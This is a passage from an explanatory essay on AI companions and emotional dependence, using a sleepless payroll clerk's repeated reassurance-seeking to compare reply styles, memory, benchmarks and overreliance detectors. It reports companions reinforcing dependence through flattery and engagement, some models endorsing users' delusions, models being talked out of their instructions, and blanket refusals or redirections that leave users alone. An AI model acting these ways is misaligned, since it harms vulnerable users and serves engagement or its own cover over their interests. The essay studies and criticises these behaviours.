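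Limits that users choose avoid several of these problems. The widow could leave hers off, and the clerk could decide at lunchtime that the app should close at eleven. As in *Digital Addiction*, any change could wait until the next day, so the clerk can't undo her decision at night. But this does nothing for people who don't think they have a problem. Asking everyone to pick a closing time when they sign up might reach some of them, though adults should be able to choose "never".

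Someone who already relies on a companion every night may also need the limit to be phased in. Character.AI reduced teenagers' hours over about four weeks, but on a schedule the company set, and helplines have never properly tested set calling times that taper off. For the clerk, the app might at first close from 3 a.m. to 6 a.m., then stay closed half an hour longer after each week she slept reasonably well. After a bad week, the hours would stay the same.

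## How should a tireless model treat someone who keeps coming back?

A usage cap cuts everyone off at the same point, whatever they are using the companion for. A developer could instead keep the companion available all night and change how it responds to people who depend on it. The parents in SPACE did something similar when they stayed with their children but stopped answering the same fearful question.

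### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, treats reliance as acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good, not because they feel compelled to.

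OpenAI's equivalent is its *Model Spec* (2025). In October 2025, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company made explicit that models should support and respect users' real-world relationships. A year later it reorganised the document around five values, which it sets out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in difficult cases.

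The payroll clerk's ninth night is a difficult case because answering her is easy, kind and exactly what she asked for. She might not meet OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance, because it concerns attachment to the model and she would take the same answer from any app. Anthropic's standard, which depends on what she would endorse, suits her better. At lunchtime she may well say she wishes she could stop asking, even though at 2 a.m. she wants a reply. But a model has to guess what she would endorse, and someone who has become dependent might sincerely approve of the dependence.

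In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues draw the same distinction between what people choose and what they would want if they were well informed and had time to think. They base a minimum standard on four values that help make human relationships appropriate: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. They leave people to decide what kind of relationship with an AI they want, if any. Benefit covers short-term effects on wellbeing, while flourishing covers longer-term growth. The nightly answer benefits the clerk for an hour but does little for her flourishing.

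Developers find it much easier to train a model on what people choose than on what they would think after a month's reflection, because they can collect ratings of replies but nobody can directly record that later view. Ratings may favour the wrong replies here. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations and found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to undermine their own judgement.

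Companies can also have a financial reason to break these standards. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. But a company that charges by the message or the month still loses income if its companion persuades the clerk to ring her sister instead. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, points out that the version of ChatGPT for teenagers is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. He takes this as an admission that OpenAI knows how to remove harmful features and keeps them for adults because they are profitable. The difference shows that such behaviour is a design choice, but it doesn't prove a profit motive, since a company could reasonably give adults more freedom.

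### Three replies at 2 a.m.

Suppose the clerk asks for the ninth time whether she will lose her job, and the companion tells her again that people rarely do over such mistakes. That reply would have been right on the first night, but the relief it brings keeps her coming back to ask again. Each answer also has to address her latest doubt, so over the nine nights she and the companion build a growing list of things that could go wrong.

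The companion could instead refuse to discuss the payroll error any more. That removes the reward for asking, but leaves her alone with the fear and no idea what to do about it. She might take the refusal as a sign that the news is bad, or ask another app. Refusing would weaken the loop only if the companion never gave in and she found that she could bear the doubt.

A better reply might read: "That sounds frightening, and I'm sorry you're awake with it again. You've asked me about this mistake nine nights running, and my answer hasn't changed. I don't think hearing it again would help for long. Could you leave the question open until morning, and notice whether the fear changes over the next half hour? You've said your sister is easy to talk to. Could you tell her tomorrow what these nights have been like?"

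This reply comforts the clerk about how she feels without making another prediction about her job. Like her friend's curt message at breakfast, it makes clear that nine nights is a lot, but without the irritation. If she waits and the fear subsides, she has some evidence that it can pass without an answer. A therapist treating OCD might cut even the sentence saying the answer hasn't changed, since it still reassures her a little.

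The wording about her sister matters too. If the clerk rings her sister every night to ask whether she will be dismissed, she has only moved the loop to another person. Telling her sister about the bad nights is different because it brings in someone who can keep an eye on her. The companion might also help her plan a conversation with her manager during the day, since only the manager could settle the question.

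She will probably ask again within minutes. When something that used to bring relief stops working, people often do it more for a while before they do it less, so the first few nights could be harder. A father using SPACE may give in at 3 a.m. because he is exhausted. A companion has the advantage of not getting tired, so it could decline the question a tenth time as gently as the first, and keep her company by talking about her garden. Keeping the model to this approach is difficult, because users can often talk a model out of its written instructions, as Kirk and colleagues found.

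The companion should also notice when the question has changed. If the clerk has received a letter calling her to a disciplinary meeting, she needs practical help with it, and a remark about repetition would be insulting. If she is thinking of suicide, the payroll error is no longer the main concern.

No trial has compared these replies. The predictions are based on learning theory and on treatments delivered by people rather than AI, and they apply best to someone who tends to seek reassurance.

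### Why the model needs to remember

None of this works unless the companion remembers the other eight nights, but memory can also strengthen the bond. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who regularly used general AI assistants for emotional support. They kept diaries for two weeks and then gave interviews. Personalised replies created a sense of familiarity, which led participants to trust the AI more. Its personal, positive and persuasive language also seemed to make them more likely to forget they were talking to a machine. The participants were volunteers who already used AI this way, so the study doesn't show how often such trust becomes dependence.

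A developer could keep the useful part of memory and limit the rest. To recognise that the clerk is back for a ninth night, a companion needs only a short log of the date, the worry and whether it gave an answer. It doesn't need to bring up her childhood or their private jokes. Ordinary retrieval can't replace the log, because it doesn't count how many times she has come back.

The clerk's statements about her own wishes may be the most valuable thing to store. If she mentions at lunchtime that she wants to stop asking, the companion can remind her of that at night. OpenAI's new Model Spec has a section on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America. A model could use that understanding to hold the clerk to her own plan, which serves what she wants on reflection. It could also use it to learn which reassurance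 soothes her most, which could deepen the habit.

Rules that restrict memory, such as Adam's Law, therefore have a drawback. An app that only counted a 14-year-old's visits might not detect that they were all about the same fear.

### What the tests score

Anthropic warns on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always live up to the document. Outsiders therefore need to test how models behave. In 2025, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face published INTIMA, a benchmark of 368 messages like those people send to AI companions. The messages cover 31 behaviours in four groups: the traits users see in the assistant, their emotional investment, their vulnerabilities, and intimacy.

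A grader decides whether each reply reinforces companionship, keeps a boundary or does neither. Flattery, claims to human qualities and attempts to keep the user talking all count as reinforcing. Replies that keep a boundary might point the user towards people or admit what the model can't do. In tests of Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, reinforcing replies were much more common than boundary-keeping ones. These models are now old. A high score for boundaries also isn't always good, since a model could get one by answering every lonely message with a statement that it is only software.

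OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduces the company's own tests of emotional reliance and uses them to compare an October 2025 update of GPT-5 with earlier models.

| What OpenAI measured | Result after the update |
|---|---|
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | 97% of replies met the company's standard, compared with 50% for the August version |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies | 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o |
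| Estimate from real conversations | About 80% fewer replies that fell short than with the August version |

OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the remaining 3% does not mean that one reply in 33 goes wrong in ordinary use. The other two results are relative, so a 42% drop could mean going from 50 bad replies in 100 to 29, or from ten to about six. OpenAI also wrote the standard that its grader applied. When clinicians rated replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. The 97% score therefore shows that the model follows OpenAI's rules closely, but experts don't fully agree on what a good reply is.

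In OpenAI's published example of the kind of reply its standard favours, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to add to what people offer, not replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. That is a sensible reply to someone who says this once. But the clerk has never said she prefers AI to people, so testing a model on remarks like this would reveal little about how it treats her.

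OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models. Anthropic's post on protecting users' wellbeing describes evaluations in two areas: suicide and self-harm, and sycophancy. Sycophancy is related to reliance, but a model could tell the clerk the truth every night and still encourage her to rely on it.

The main weakness of most tests is that they judge one reply at a time. All nine of the companion's answers to the clerk could pass, because each is accurate and kind, and only the series is a problem. Longer simulations improve on this. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play users with 30 invented personalities in 16-turn conversations. Some of these users had delusions about AI, including delusions involving emotional dependence on it, while others were equally distressed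 but not deluded.

All six chatbots recognised distress about as well in deluded users as in the other group, but some were much less likely to direct deluded users to help. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed a delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies to deluded users, compared with 41% for one older open model and 53% to 61% for three smaller ones. Bad replies were associated with gradually accepting the user's premises, not with emotional warmth. Instructing a model to assess the user's distress before replying didn't fix the problem, but instructing it to look for delusions helped when the model was also given guidance on how to respond.

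The clerk isn't deluded, so these results apply to her only by analogy. They suggest that a companion could sympathise with her safely as long as it didn't accept that she must have certainty tonight, and that detecting the repetition won't be enough unless the model can also respond to it appropriately. But even 16 turns fit into one evening, so a test for the clerk's case would have a simulated user return on many nights, with the model's memory switched on, and compare the ninth reply with the first. It should also include users who have new information or simply enjoy the company, so that a model can't pass by treating every regular visitor as a problem.

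### Detecting dependence in real conversations

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could detect signs of overreliance in donated Replika and Character.AI chats. They used three open models to build a detector for each of 14 behaviours. One behaviour was emotional deference, in which a user lets the AI decide, for example, whether they are overthinking a relationship. The researchers judged each detector mainly by its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. They required a score of at least 0.70 out of 1.

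Twelve of the 14 behaviours had a detector that passed. The two that didn't, returning compulsively and having no need to talk to others, were the closest to strict dependence. No detector found any of the six cases, though that is a very small test. Compulsive return was also hard to detect because each detector was given only a message and at most five turns on either side, not weeks of conversation.

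The passing scores would probably be lower in real use, because Nguyen and colleagues gave the detectors one real case for every four other messages, while emotional deference appeared in only about 0.7% of users' messages. The best detector for emotional deference scored 0.93, which could mean that it found 93% of the real cases in the test and that 93% of its alarms were correct.

- Among 100 test messages, 20 are real cases. The detector finds about 18.6 of them and wrongly flags about 1.4 of the other 80, an error rate of 1.75%.
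- Among 10,000 ordinary messages, about 68 are real cases, and the detector finds about 64.
- It also wrongly flags 1.75% of the remaining 9,932, or about 174.
- Only 64 of its 238 alarms are therefore correct, or about 27%.

This calculation may be too pessimistic, because half of the other messages in the test were deliberately confusing and ordinary chat might cause fewer errors. A company looking for something rare should still expect many false alarms. A pattern over several weeks is better evidence about a person than a single alarm, which means little on its own.

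Nguyen and colleagues recommend mild responses that fit the behaviour, and stronger evidence before anything more intrusive.

| Recurring pattern | Suggested response | How it might apply to the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving judgements to the AI | Ask for the user's own view first, or offer several possibilities | Ask how likely she thinks dismissal is before giving an opinion |
| Treating the AI as the only source of support | Encourage other sources | Mention her sister |
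| Distress about the relationship with the AI | Remind the user that the companion may change | Probably not needed, since her fear is about work |

They say that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic step, such as cutting off access or alerting another person.

### Who decides that nine nights is too many?

A companion that comments on the clerk's habits could be paternalistic. She is an adult, and may know that she is asking for comfort she doesn't strictly need. Nguyen and colleagues accept that any label of overreliance assumes something about how people ought to seek support, and that these assumptions could most burden people with few alternatives. Anthropic also tells Claude not to moralise or impose its own idea of what is good for someone.

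The best reply to this objection is to ask her. One afternoon, the companion could mention that the same worry has come up on several nights and ask what she would like it to do next time. If she asks it to hold back, it would be following her instructions by holding back at 2 a.m., and she could change them the next day. If she says she just wants an answer, it should normally give one and perhaps raise the matter again after a few weeks. Manzini and colleagues argue that accepting terms and conditions at the start isn't enough for a long relationship with an AI, because people can't foresee how they will come to use it.

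The 85-year-old widow doesn't need such a conversation just because she talks to her companion every evening. She isn't stuck on one fear, and on reflection she may be glad of the habit.

### When redirection feels like rejection

Suggestions to seek other help can hurt, even when well meant. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study told her chatbot about her problems, and it suggested a therapist, adding that she could then talk without putting people off. She replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. Another user felt sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. Suggesting that she talk to friends might have made her feel worse.

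The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule that can backfire. The company fears that a model trained to follow the rule even when it doesn't help could learn to protect itself instead of meeting people's needs. A companion that ended every sad conversation with a helpline number would be following such a rule.

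Whether a reply is good also depends on the companion's role. An article on Stuff, a South African technology site, argues that it is clearly wrong for a chatbot acting as a friend to change the subject when someone says they are depressed, though this might be acceptable from a tutor. Manzini and colleagues point out that general assistants blur these roles, as when a teenager learning to code starts confiding in the tutor. They suggest therapists as a possible model because their professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance. But a therapist has training and a clear role from the start. A companion sold as a boyfriend would sound cold if it suddenly adopted a therapist's manner, so developers would have to set expectations much earlier.

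A companion can reduce the risk by responding to what the person has said first, and only then suggesting someone else to talk to. It should name someone the user has mentioned, not "friends and family" in general, and it shouldn't repeat the suggestion every night. If the user has nobody, it can acknowledge that and stay in the conversation, then help look for a group or an affordable service on another day.

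### Keeping watch without spying

A companion has to keep track of someone's distress to detect patterns in it, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that safety monitoring could become surveillance. A record that the clerk is frightened and awake at 2 a.m. would be valuable to a company that wanted to sell her something or keep her online. Manzini and colleagues also worry that emotionally dependent users could be manipulated into sharing more private data.

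The companion has to process each message to answer it, so the added risk comes from the lasting record. A company could let the clerk see, correct and delete the log, and could promise not to use it for advertising or to increase engagement. It could also analyze the log on its own computers, as Nguyen and colleagues did with donated chats to avoid sending them to outside AI companies. If the clerk is deciding whether to keep a log, she should know that without one the companion will continue to treat every night as the first.
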